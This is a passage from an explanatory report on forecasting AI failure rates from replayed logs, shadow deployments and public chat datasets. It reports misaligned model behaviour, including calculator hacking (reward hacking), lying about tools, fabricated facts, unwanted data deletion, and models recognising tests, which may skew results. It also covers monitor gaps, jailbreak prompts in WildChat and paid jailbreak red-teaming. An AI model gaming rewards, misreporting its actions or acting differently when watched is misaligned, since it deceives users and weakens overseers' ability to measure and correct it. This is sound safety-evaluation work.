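where *x* is the unsafe share on Challenging Prompts and *q* is the rate in real traffic. They had only three earlier models to fit it to, so the estimates were fragile. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, such as fraud, and the formula converted this to 0.7 failures per 100,000 turns. The real rate was 11.4, and the replay had forecast 12.0.

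OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 for its replay forecasts. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast is about 15 or 6.7. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some categories are hundreds of times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next. A forecaster who expected no change would also get a high correlation.

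Expecting no change turned out to be hard to beat. Before the test, the team publicly registered the hypothesis that replay would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than simply reusing GPT-5.2's. It scored a forecast *p* by the average negative log-likelihood,

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] ÷ *N*,

where *K* is the number of failures among *N* real turns. A lower score means that the forecast made the actual result less surprising. The replays scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The *p*-value was 0.66, so if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to replay would occur about two thirds of the time.

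A few common categories dominated the average. GPT-5.2 lied about its tools in 65 of every 100,000 turns, and the replay forecast 198 for GPT-5.4. The real figure was 207, so the replay closely predicted the threefold rise. For fabricated facts, which are statements that a model presents as true while its own reasoning indicates otherwise, the replay forecast a fall from 268 to 127, but the rate rose to 322. Without this one error, the replay would have won overall instead of losing.

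The replay forecast was more accurate than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rates changed by at least 1.5×, and in 3 of the other 9. Reusing the old rate works well when little has changed, but it gives a developer no warning that something is about to get worse.

The comparison with Challenging Prompts depends on which set of forecasts one uses. The team registered its first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. These forecasts were better than the Challenging Prompts estimates on average, but the difference could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.13). The team then made its replays more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone had looked at the real rates. The new forecasts were clearly better than the Challenging Prompts estimates (*p* = 0.006).

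After seeing the results, the researchers found a mistake in how they had calculated the Challenging Prompts estimates. Correcting it improved those estimates and weakened the result to *p* = 0.047. They write that, because the correction came so late, nobody should treat the final test as confirmatory. They also found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, an error that favoured their own method. They deserve credit for reporting two corrections that made replay look worse. But the March forecasts are the only ones OpenAI could have used to decide on the launch, and they didn't clearly beat either alternative.

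### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which means scoring well in training without doing what the developer intended. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. In GPT-5.2 it occurred in 11 of every 100,000 turns, and the forecast from the replay was that the rate would fall to 1.7 in GPT-5.4. It rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

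An error like this can arise because people ask the new model for different things, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions inside ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own real conversations. Writing *r* for a failure rate,

forecast ÷ real rate = [*r*(5.4 → 5.2) ÷ *r*(5.4 → 5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) ÷ real rate].

The first bracket compares the same model on old and new prefixes, so it measures the effect of changes in what people asked. The second compares replayed results with real ones on the same kind of prefixes, so it measures how realistic the replay was. The two errors can partly cancel if one is too high and the other too low.

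Unrealistic replays caused most of the largest errors. With a perfectly realistic replay, the worst forecast in any category would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the lack of realism must account for a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect the main cause was that their replays generated answers with different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch they have since fixed. Calculator hacking depends on a browser tool, so it would be especially sensitive to such a difference.

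Removing personal details from the stored conversations may cause errors too. In the GPT-5.5 report, OpenAI suspected that this step was causing responses to be wrongly flagged for fabricated facts, possibly more often for one model than another.

The small effect of changing prefixes is encouraging, but all four models were versions of one product, released within about seven months to much the same users. Williams and colleagues warn against expecting the same result when a new model can do something its predecessors couldn't. Even while the model stayed the same, failure rates varied from week to week, and in the typical category this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. Updates to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this variation. The researchers took prefixes from a long period and now think the most recent ones might have worked better.

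A developer moving from a small preview to a public release faces a much bigger change in users. Hicke and Tomlinson found that new users drove most of the shift in how people used Copilot, and a replay of the preview's conversations would contain nothing from people who joined after the preview.

### Finding failures that nobody has listed

A replay can reveal a failure that the old model never had, because the new model writes all the answers. When Williams and colleagues ran their audit on a replay with GPT-5.1, the audit identified calculator hacking, although the prefixes came from conversations with GPT-5. If OpenAI had run the audit before launch, it would have known about the behavior in advance. A random sample of earlier requests was enough to elicit it, without any user deliberately provoking GPT-5.1.

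Calculator hacking is the only new kind of misaligned behaviour the team knows of in ChatGPT over the period, so the audit has passed only one test. The researchers call the evidence limited, partly because calculator hacking was fairly common in GPT-5.1. They also ran the audit when the behaviour was already known.

For GPT-5.4, the audit, done after release, covered about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. Under the team's assumptions, that rules out any that occurs in more than about 0.003 percent of turns, the rate at which the sample would be expected to contain about 20 examples. Before release, the team had only about 200,000 GPT-5.2 prefixes to replay, so the same assumptions give a limit of 20 in 200,000, or 0.01 percent. A failure that occurs once in 20,000 turns could go undetected in that replay and still happen 50,000 times in a billion turns.

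The assumption that the audit misses nothing with ten examples is also optimistic. OpenAI tested a related monitor, which it uses on its employees' coding sessions, by deleting the description of one kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions and checking whether it still caught examples. The monitor rates severity from 0 to 4. It still rated 95 percent of the serious cases 2 or higher, but it rated fewer than half of them 3, and staff mainly review cases rated 3 or 4. The monitor would therefore have detected most failures of an unfamiliar kind, but a person might never have read them. OpenAI says it is developing extra steps to pass unusual cases with lower ratings to reviewers.

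### Whether models can tell a replay from real use

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. According to OpenAI, it has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort real use from tests. It correctly identified 99 to 100 percent of traditional evaluations, mainly from obvious clues such as exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py". It classed only 5.1 percent of replayed conversations as tests, about the same as the 5.4 percent rate for real conversations.

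The real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests came largely from people informally trying out what the model could do or seeking help with schoolwork. Some boundary-pushing by real users therefore looks like a test. A model might make this mistake more often with conversations from curious early adopters than with everyday use, although the study didn't compare the two.

A model that can identify a test when prompted may not have reasoned about being tested during the task, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an alignment evaluation. They found such statements in 0.018 percent of real conversations, 0.007 percent of replayed ones, and 27 percent of runs in tests for scheming (secretly working against developers or users). Most of the statements in the scheming tests came from one large set, where the rate was 44 percent, and 8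 of the 15 sets had none.

The broadest measure was metagaming, which is any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model. It appeared in 0.12 percent of real conversations and 0.08 percent of replayed ones, but in 62 percent of runs in the scheming tests and 76 percent in the reward-hacking tests. On every measure, replayed conversations were far closer to real use than these tests were.

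This is an advantage of real prompts over invented ones, and it doesn't favour a uniform sample over Challenging Prompts. This comparison excluded Challenging Prompts, but real users wrote them too, so they presumably look real. OpenAI acknowledges that its other tests based on real traffic don't have this problem.

Newer models may be more likely to recognise that a replayed conversation is a test. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, using another model to imitate the tools. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of the replays, compared with 2.8 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was 0.76 percent in the original sessions, which came from several models. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, but part of that improvement could be because Astra suspected a test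 more often.

OpenAI checked this by leaving out tasks in which either model's reasoning showed such awareness, and Astra still received about 57 percent fewer serious flags. But this check only removes tasks in which a model writes down its suspicion, and the same report found that Astra had more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what appears in its written reasoning. OpenAI gives more weight to a second check, in which Sol saw a real session beside a replayed one. Sol mistook the replay for the real one 42.6 percent of the time, fairly close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, though Astra may notice clues that Sol misses. The drop in serious flags is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

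### When users don't give up

A replay produces only one new answer. The earlier answers came from the old model, and the user was reacting to them. Replaying the later part of Roose's conversation with Bing would show a developer how a new model treats someone whose chatbot has already declared its love, but not whether the conversation would have reached that point with the new model, or what Roose would have tried if it hadn't.

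This matters most for persistent users. Suppose the old model complied with a forbidden request at the first attempt, so the log contains only one. The new model refuses such requests nine times in ten, so the replay gives a 10 percent chance of failure. But many users who are refused will try again. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, about two thirds of those who had met a refusal had tried again at some point. If a user makes up to five attempts, each with an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent.

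The failure rate per attempt is still 10 percent, as forecast, but the user now makes about four attempts on average instead of one. Forbidden requests will therefore make up a larger share of the new model's traffic than of the old log, and the overall failure rate will be higher than the replay estimate.

A replay can also make a new model look worse than it is. If a user wore the old model down over 20 turns, the later prefixes contain many answers in which the old model had already started to give in. The new model may continue that pattern, even though it would have refused firmly at the start and the conversation would never have gone so far.

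In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. That is plausible for an average over ordinary ChatGPT use, where few people keep trying to break the rules. The result is weaker evidence about logs from a preview, where persistent users may account for much of the traffic and many of the failures.

OpenAI uses separate tests for long, difficult conversations. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes simulated users who talk to the model about subjects such as self-harm and emotional dependence and respond to what it says. Graders check every answer, while OpenAI's standard tests check only the last one. Because the conversations are difficult by design, they can reveal failures that a replay would miss, but their failure rates don't apply to real users.

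### Use in later safety reports

OpenAI has used replays alongside Challenging Prompts in several reports on new models. In April 2026 it called the GPT-5.5 forecasts experimental, because replays of GPT-5.4 differed noticeably from that model's real behaviour. By July, in the GPT-5.6 report, it considered the method better validated. It forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much forbidden content as GPT-5.5 on average, with sexual content rising from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of turns and unacceptable answers about mental health falling from 0.03 to 0.02 percent.

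Those were the only two changes in content that passed OpenAI's test for statistical significance. The test was lenient because it allowed a 10 percent chance of a false alarm in each category and didn't adjust for the number of categories. If there were ten categories and no real changes, about one would pass by chance. OpenAI concluded that the rise in sexual content didn't materially change the model's risk. It also reports that replays have informed its safety measures and release decisions, but it doesn't describe a case in which they changed one.

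Replays seem to have become more realistic. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own prefixes, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, although several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be chance. The replay of GPT-5.6 Sol contained no calculator hacking. With the earlier method, this absence would have been weak evidence, because that method's forecast for GPT-5.4 was only a twentieth of the real rate.

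Checking these forecasts against the real rates after release should make them trustworthy, but OpenAI didn't do this for GPT-5.5. It explained that it had changed its replay method too much for a fair comparison. For harassment, the April report forecast 56 violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.5, and the July report forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet the July report found no significant difference between the two models in this category, so most of the apparent improvement must come from changes in measurement. OpenAI has promised to prioritize checks after release in future reports.

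Outside reaction has been fairly favourable. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the shift from challenging prompts to real traffic, arguing that it matters little if someone can trick a model into hateful statements as long as these are rare in practice. This argument works for hateful statements, but much less well for outputs such as weapon instructions, where one success by a determined user could cause serious harm. Thezvi also complains that many of OpenAI's measurements can't be compared with those in earlier reports because the methods have changed.

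The July report also includes a forecast, based on replays of employees' coding sessions, that GPT-5.6 Sol would take actions that were seriously unwanted, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of a similar size when it monitored its staff's actual use of the new model. But some of the replayed sessions came from employees who were already using a near-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so this was an easier test than forecasting from the old model's logs alone.

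## Running a new system in shadow mode

In shadow mode, a developer runs a new system on requests as they arrive, rather than on past requests as in a replay, and records its outputs without showing them to users or acting on them. Users keep using the old system and normally notice nothing.

Suppose a shop has a chatbot that grants or refuses refunds and wants to replace it with a new version. Each request goes to both versions. The old version answers the customer, while the new version's decision goes only into a log. A program compares the two decisions and flags the requests where they differ. Staff review the flagged requests, or a sample if there are too many, and decide which version was right.

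The disagreements alone are enough to find out which version makes fewer mistakes. When the versions agree on a yes-or-no decision, they are both right or both wrong, so those cases cancel out:

new error rate − old error rate = (cases where only the new version is wrong − cases where only the old version is wrong) ÷ all cases.

If the two versions disagree on 2,000 of 100,000 requests, and the new one is wrong in 500 of these and the old one in 1,500, the new version's error rate is 1 percentage point lower. But staff can't calculate either version's error rate from the disagreements alone, because both versions may make the same mistake. If they did so on 3,000 other requests, their error rates would be 3.5 and 4.5 percent, not 0.5 and 1.5 percent. To find shared mistakes, staff also have to check a random sample of the requests on which the versions agree. Written answers are harder to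 compare, because two differently worded answers may both be good.

Shadow mode improves on replay because its inputs are current and pass through the real product's software. OpenAI's researchers suspect that a software mismatch spoiled their forecast for calculator hacking, and shadow mode might have avoided that mismatch. But the new system has to be ready for live traffic, the developer has to pay for two answers to every request, and collecting a month of traffic takes a month. Users also see only the old system's answers, so shadow mode, like replay, can't show what they would have typed after seeing the new system's answers.

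In an A/B test, the developer can see whether users of the new version complain, rephrase their requests or leave. A limited release, such as the Bing preview, also lets people use the new system, but usually has no randomly chosen comparison group. Both can reveal consequences that shadow mode can't, but only by letting them happen.

The first system of its kind has no older version to shadow, but it can shadow people if they already do the job. Tesla tried this with drivers.

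### Tesla's plans in 2016

Tesla's *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016) describes a change to Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, meant to let a car's radar trigger the brakes without confirmation from the camera. The main difficulty was false alarms. A discarded drinks can with its hollow end facing the car can appear on radar as a large obstacle, and a road sign above a rise can seem to be directly in the car's path.

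At first, the car would not brake when its radar detected signs, bridges or other stationary objects. Its computer would note their positions, "silently compare when it would have braked to the driver action", and upload the result. If several cars drove safely past an object, Tesla would add it to a list of things to ignore. Once the data showed that false braking would be rare, cars would start to brake gently, and they would use full force only when the system was about 99.99 percent certain of a collision.

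A month later Tesla extended the idea to driving as a whole. Chapman (2016) reported in *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars* that every new Tesla would have self-driving hardware and run it in shadow mode, recording when it might have avoided or caused an accident. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, hoped eventually to persuade regulators with statistically significant evidence that the technology would prevent crashes and deaths. Tesla would not let the system control the car until then.

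Tesla was also using limited releases. Musk told reporters in September 2016 that roughly 1,000 customers were trying early versions of the new Autopilot software and reporting what felt right or wrong, according to a transcript published by the news site Electrek. Shadow mode can't collect that kind of feedback because the software being tested doesn't control the car, so drivers can't feel whether it brakes too sharply.

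### What disagreement with a driver shows

If the radar would have braked for a bridge that several drivers passed under safely at full speed, the radar was almost certainly wrong. Most disagreements are harder to interpret. A driver who brakes when the system wouldn't have may have spotted a child near the kerb, or may be looking for a parking space. Agreement doesn't prove much either, because a driver and a computer can both miss a cyclist.

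Predictions are easier to check than decisions. Andrej Karpathy, then the head of Tesla's AI work, told investors about a neural network that predicted whether a car in the next lane was about to cut in. A program could check a few seconds later whether the car had done so. But a decision to brake would have changed what happened next, and shadow mode records only what happened without it. To show that the system would have prevented a crash, Tesla would have to reconstruct the seconds before the impact and simulate what would have happened if the system had braked.

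A shadowed system also never has to recover from its own mistakes. For example, a driving system might steer a centimetre too far to the right every second. In shadow mode, the human driver keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so each error looks trivial. If the system were in control and didn't correct itself, the car would be 60 centimetres off course after a minute.

These problems weaken the case that Musk hoped to make to regulators. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they were at least as safe as American drivers. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they would have to travel 275 million miles, which matches the 3 ÷ *p* rule. Tesla's customers could cover that distance fairly quickly. But a person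 drives the car in shadow mode, so a lack of deaths would be evidence about the person's driving rather than the system's.

Shadow data is much better at showing that a system isn't ready than that it is. If the radar would have braked hard at every tenth bridge, Tesla could have learned this without endangering anyone.

### How Tesla chose what to upload

Tesla's cars record far more video than the company can review, so it needed rules for choosing what to collect. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021) summarises a talk in which Karpathy described more than 200 such rules, called triggers (221, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed). Some triggers detected inconsistencies, such as a mismatch between two cameras or between a camera and the radar. Others detected situations that might be difficult, such as entering a tunnel or following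 a car with objects on its roof.

Tesla ran a new network in shadow mode on customers' cars and compared its output with the old network, the radar and the driver's behaviour. Engineers used triggers to find mistakes, corrected them, and added examples to the training data where necessary. They went through seven rounds of this. To label the videos, they used larger networks that were too slow to run in a car but could look at what happened both before and after a given moment. People checked the results.

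A disagreement between the camera network and the radar showed that at least one was wrong, but not which. Tesla had upgraded radar to a primary sensor five years before Karpathy's talk, but by the time he spoke, the company had started selling cars without it. Karpathy said that the cameras and their network had become a hundred times better and that the radar was "starting to contribute noise".

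Triggers are a sensible way to find failures, but the videos they select are a poor basis for estimating how common those failures are because, like OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, they were chosen because something looked wrong or difficult. The company could correct for this by also collecting a small random sample of ordinary driving and reweighting the two sets.

A random sample might also reveal failures that no trigger covers. Karpathy doubted that Tesla could automate the writing of triggers, because a person first has to realise that something like a tunnel will be a problem. *Dynamically Typed* raised the possibility that unlit traffic lights on the back of a moving truck might become Tesla's 222nd trigger.

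### Choosing cautious drivers for the beta

In October 2020 Tesla began giving customers a beta version of software that drove on city streets. It could change lanes and navigate around other vehicles (Axios, *We're all guinea pigs for Tesla's latest self-driving tech*, 2020). This was a limited release, because the software controlled the car while the customer supervised. According to Carscoops (2021), the early versions went to roughly 2,000 people, mostly Tesla employees and devoted owners.

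A year later Tesla opened the beta to more customers and used a safety score to decide who could join first. Tesla's *Safety Score Beta* explains how the company calculates the score from sensors in the car. It starts with a rate of 0.68 predicted collisions per 1.6 million kilometres and multiplies this by a factor for each of five habits: triggering collision warnings, braking hard, turning aggressively, following too closely, and ignoring warnings until Autopilot shuts off. Then

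score = 115.4 − 22.5 × predicted collisions.

A driver with none of these habits scores 100. If 5 percent of a driver's braking counts as hard and everything else is perfect, the predicted rate rises to 1.24 and the score falls to 87.

In a post quoted by SlashGear's *Elon Musk Reveals How Many "Perfect" Tesla Drivers Will Get Next FSD* (2021), Musk said the new version would go first to about 1,000 owners with perfect scores. Tesla would then wait several days to see how it went before releasing it to drivers with scores of 99 and below. Electrek reported that an investor with a score of 37 also got the software, so the screening wasn't completely strict. The site also noted that false collision warnings could lower a careful driver's score.

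The score mostly measures how people drive manually, whereas a beta tester's job is to watch the software and take over when necessary. Driving on Autopilot doesn't count towards the score, except when a driver ignores three warnings and the system shuts off. A shutoff lowers an otherwise perfect day's score only to 95, a smaller penalty than for the hard braking above. The size of this penalty hardly mattered while Tesla admitted only perfect scorers, but it mattered more as the threshold fell.

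The Bing preview attracted people who wanted to see what would make the chatbot misbehave, whereas Tesla's score favoured cautious drivers. That selection probably biases measurements in different directions. Cautious drivers may take over early, so they would intervene more often but crash less than Tesla owners in general. They may also do more of their driving on quiet roads, where collision warnings and hard braking are rarer than in a crowded city. The log would then cover fewer of the streets where the software most needed testing.

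*Only Safe Drivers Get Self-Driving*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, supports restricting risky features to the safest drivers but calls it "reckless" to recruit customers to test unproven technology. It urges companies to first prove under controlled conditions that the technology is safe. Picking careful testers probably reduces the danger, including to people outside the car, but it also makes the log less representative. Reweighting can't fully correct this if some kinds of driver are missing altogether. Shadow mode avoids this trade-off because a company can run it in every car, however well its owner drives.

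### A silent trial in a children's hospital

Medical researchers call the same method a silent trial. A model makes predictions about current patients, but the doctors treating them don't see the results. This protects patients from bad advice and prevents doctors' reactions from distorting the measured accuracy of the model. If a doctor acts on a correct prediction that a patient is about to deteriorate, the patient may recover, and the prediction will look like a false alarm.

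In 2022 Jethro Kwong and colleagues at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto described a silent trial of a model that predicted which infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney, had an obstruction. They measured the model's performance by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that it gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen infant with an obstruction than to a randomly chosen infant without one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

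The model's AUC was 0.90 during development but 0.50 in the silent trial, so it did no better than guessing on new patients. Kwong and colleagues found that the patients' ages, the balance between left and right kidneys, and the image format had changed. After they corrected for these differences, the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91 on two sets of silent-trial data.

The researchers discovered, without misleading any doctors, that a test on stored records had made a useless model look good. The later results are encouraging, but they don't show that doctors would make better decisions with the model's help. Doctors might ignore it or trust it when they shouldn't. Researchers need a trial in which doctors see the predictions to learn whether their decisions improve.

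### A safeguard on Claude's live traffic

A developer can also shadow-test a safeguard, such as a filter that stops a chatbot from giving dangerous answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Anthropic built to catch jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A simple formula called a linear probe computes a score from Claude's internal activity while Claude writes an answer. If the score is high enough, a second model also scores the conversation, and the system combines the two scores.

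Cunningham and colleagues ran this system in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of the traffic to the second model, and the system flagged 0.05 percent of queries. They define the flag rate as the share of queries refused, but in a shadow deployment this should mean the share the system would have refused if it had been active.

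Even if every flag were a mistake, the safeguard would wrongly block only 0.05 percent of queries. An earlier version had refused 0.38 percent of production traffic.

Testing on live traffic was useful here because stored conversations had only roughly predicted refusal rates. The researchers had set two earlier designs to refuse 0.1 percent of conversations in WildChat, a public collection. On production traffic, one refused 0.073 percent and the other 0.038 percent, a nearly twofold difference.

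A low flag rate doesn't show that the safeguard catches attacks, because a filter that never flagged anything would have a rate of zero. Shadow mode is also a poor test of this, since attackers who aren't blocked have no reason to try something else. Cunningham and colleagues therefore paid people to attack an active version. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, the attackers found one serious weakness, but no one method that could extract detailed answers to all eight test questions.

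Shadowing a safeguard also takes unusually little computing power. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its system adds about 1 percent to the computing power needed. Shadowing Claude with another model of the same size would take roughly twice the computing power for every conversation covered.

### Agents that can't see the results of their actions

A chatbot in shadow mode can finish its answer without affecting anything, but an agent usually can't finish its task, because each step depends on the result of the previous one. If a shadowed coding agent tries to install a package and run a program, it can't continue without output showing whether the installation worked and what the program printed. The developer can't supply those results without letting the agent act.

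As long as the new agent takes exactly the same steps as the old one, the developer can show it the results that the old agent received. But the two will probably diverge before long. If they have a 99 percent chance of choosing the same action at each step, the chance that they still match after 200 steps is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. The tasks on which they diverge are also the most interesting, since they will include any new kind of misbehaviour.

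Replays of stored tasks have the same problem. Williams and colleagues point out that giving an unreleased model access to the real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, such as leaking private data or damaging a company's files.

Their solution was to simulate the tools with a language model. They took roughly 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, and had a new model redo the final turn of each. Whenever the new model used a tool, the simulator generated what the tool might have returned.

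Williams and colleagues let the simulator read the original session, so it could return the same result for an identical command and a plausible variation for a similar one. They also gave it a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could actually run commands that didn't need outside systems. It could search a database of tool results from other sessions and look things up in network services through a read-only connection.

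To test how realistic the simulations were, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same task, in random order, and asked it to pick the real one. When the simulation had no extra help, GPT-5.4 picked the simulated ending 11.6 percent of the time. When the simulation had all four kinds of help, that rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. If GPT-5.4 recognised a share *d* of the simulated endings and guessed on the rest, it would pick the simulated one in (1 − *d*) ÷ 2 of cases. On that assumption, the share it recognised fell from 77 percent to 1 percent.

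This is a strong result, partly because GPT-5.5 wrote the simulated endings and GPT-5.4 the real ones, so the judge could also have used differences in style to tell them apart. But GPT-5.4 was both the judge and the simulator, and it may have overlooked the kinds of mistakes it tends to make itself. The researchers also refined the simulator over eight rounds of testing against this judge, though they strengthened the judge during those rounds.

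A realistic result can also be wrong. If the agent runs a command that would have deleted a customer database and the simulator returns a harmless error message, the result may look genuine but not show the damage. The original session helps the simulator least when the new model acts very differently from the old one, so the simulation may be least reliable for the most unusual behaviour.

Comparing rates of misbehaviour is a more direct check. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own past tasks with simulated tools, the rates in each category were similar to those in the real sessions. This suggests the simulator's errors didn't greatly distort the averages, at least for a model whose real behaviour was already in the logs.

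OpenAI's employees are unusual early users. They get new models before anyone else, many of them know how the models work, and they use them to build AI systems. The researchers sampled only tasks for which they had the complete state of the code, so they left out work they couldn't reconstruct. An outside customer might ask an agent to negotiate with a supplier by email, and a copy of the code won't help a simulator predict the supplier's reply.

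## Public chat logs as a substitute for private ones

Replays and shadow runs both need traffic that usually only the developer can see. A government institute, a university or a rival company can pay to send a new model as many prompts as it likes, but it doesn't know what the model's users are asking. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, explain that AI companies usually can't share users' conversations because they are private. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, wrote that companies withhold the data because they treat it as their property and worry about competitors. Both explanations are probably true, and removing names from the logs would help only with privacy.

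Outside evaluators rely on conversations that people have agreed to make public. These may differ a great deal from what people type into ChatGPT today, and only a company with private logs can measure how much the difference matters. OpenAI did so in June 2026, using WildChat.

### Free chatbots in exchange for consent

To build WildChat, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two free chatbots on Hugging Face, one running GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4. Users didn't need an account, but they had to accept an agreement on data collection and click "OK" on a second message warning that their data might be published or shared. The researchers gathered about a million conversations between April 2023 and the end of April 2024. Before releasing them, they used software to remove names, phone numbers and similar details.

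About 59 percent of the conversations consist of a single prompt and answer. In a sample sorted by task, 62 percent of prompts were requests for help with creative or other writing, and 7 percent were about coding.

WildChat also contains a lot of boundary-pushing. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6 percent of user messages, mostly for sexual content. It flagged only 0.16 percent in ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. Zhao and colleagues suspect that anonymity attracted people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid on a site that required registration.

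Seven well-known jailbreak prompts appear almost 10,000 times in total. The most common asks for explicit stories, and 211 users sent it 3,903 times, or about 18 times each. A toxicity filter flagged 62 percent of the answers to it. More users (531) sent the better-known "Do Anything Now" prompt, but the filter flagged only 16 percent of the answers.

### Model comparisons and donated histories

LMSYS-Chat-1M is about the same size as WildChat. Zheng and colleagues collected it from a free website where visitors could talk to one of 25 models or compare two side by side. Visitors consented by accepting the site's terms of use. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions, in which people probe and compare models. The dataset is therefore a good source of difficult prompts, but it may not show how people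 use chatbots every day.

Visitors also treated the models differently. The moderation tool flagged something the user wrote in 23 percent of conversations with Vicuna-33B, but in only 3 percent of those with Llama-2-13B-chat. Any difference between the two models' failure rates in this log could therefore partly reflect differences in what their users wrote. Zheng and colleagues thought the prompts were valuable even without the original answers, since other models could answer them again.

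Researchers can also ask people to donate past conversations. European data protection law lets users request a copy of their data, which they can pass on. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 people $5 each for their ChatGPT conversations and called the collection InVivoGPT. Health was the most common subject. The donors had written most of their messages before they knew of the study, so they had no reason to behave differently for researchers, as WildChat's users might have. But donors needed at least 100 past conversations to take part, so this collection also leans towards heavy users.

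| Collection | Conversations | Users | Period | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 1,039,785 | about 205,000 | April 2023 to April 2024 | 2.5 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 | about 210,000 | April to August 2023 | 2.0 |
| InVivoGPT | 138,231 | 300 | December 2022 to January 2026 | 6.0 |

The user counts for the first two collections are numbers of internet addresses, which only roughly match numbers of people.

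Other teams have gathered donations on a larger scale. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) draws on 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses histories from 613 people and covers Claude, Grok and DeepSeek as well as ChatGPT. But its research team doesn't share the raw conversations with third parties, and neither do Karnam and colleagues, who plan to delete theirs within three years of finishing the project. A team can therefore collect excellent data through donation that other evaluators can't use to test models.

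*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people seek personal advice from chatbots, used a tool that suggests a way round this. Donors upload their chat history, a language model labels each message, and the donor receives a file with the labels and some statistics but none of the text. They can inspect the file before sending it to the researchers. A safety team could adapt the tool to replay each conversation on a new model and return only the grader's verdicts. Recruiting enough donors would be difficult, though. Of the 932 people who started the study's screening survey, 139 qualified and 52 completed the study.

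### OpenAI's test of WildChat

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 random WildChat conversations on GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and compared the failure rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic. On average, the WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent private conversations.

The forecasts were also right about which of two models would behave better 63.9 percent of the time. This is clearly better than guessing (*p* = 0.0025), but an outsider who relied on them would still be wrong more than a third of the time. Some of those mistakes would matter little, because the two models behaved almost equally well.

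OpenAI's graders use a model's full reasoning to judge whether the model was dishonest, but outside evaluators usually can't see that reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5× to 3.1×, though the difference could be due to chance.

The post by Sheahan and Carroll reports 3.6× and 4.0× for the same comparison. They say their figures differ from the paper's because they also tested o3 and GPT-5. Their categories differ slightly too, including biological risk but leaving out sexual content involving minors and a model's statements that it is being evaluated. In their analysis, hiding the reasoning hurt forecasts of concealed uncertainty most, roughly tripling their error. That makes sense, because a confident answer looks much the same whether or not the model had doubts.

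Six kinds of misbehaviour that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools or falsely promising to work in the background, had forecast errors about 37 times as large as the other kinds. A few very large misses must account for most of that gap, because 95 percent of all the forecasts were within a factor of about 11. Even so, WildChat is a poor place to look for such failures because it contains little work with tools. The real rates in this test came from ChatGPT, and forecasts from WildChat would presumably be even worse for a coding agent.

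### Why such old data worked

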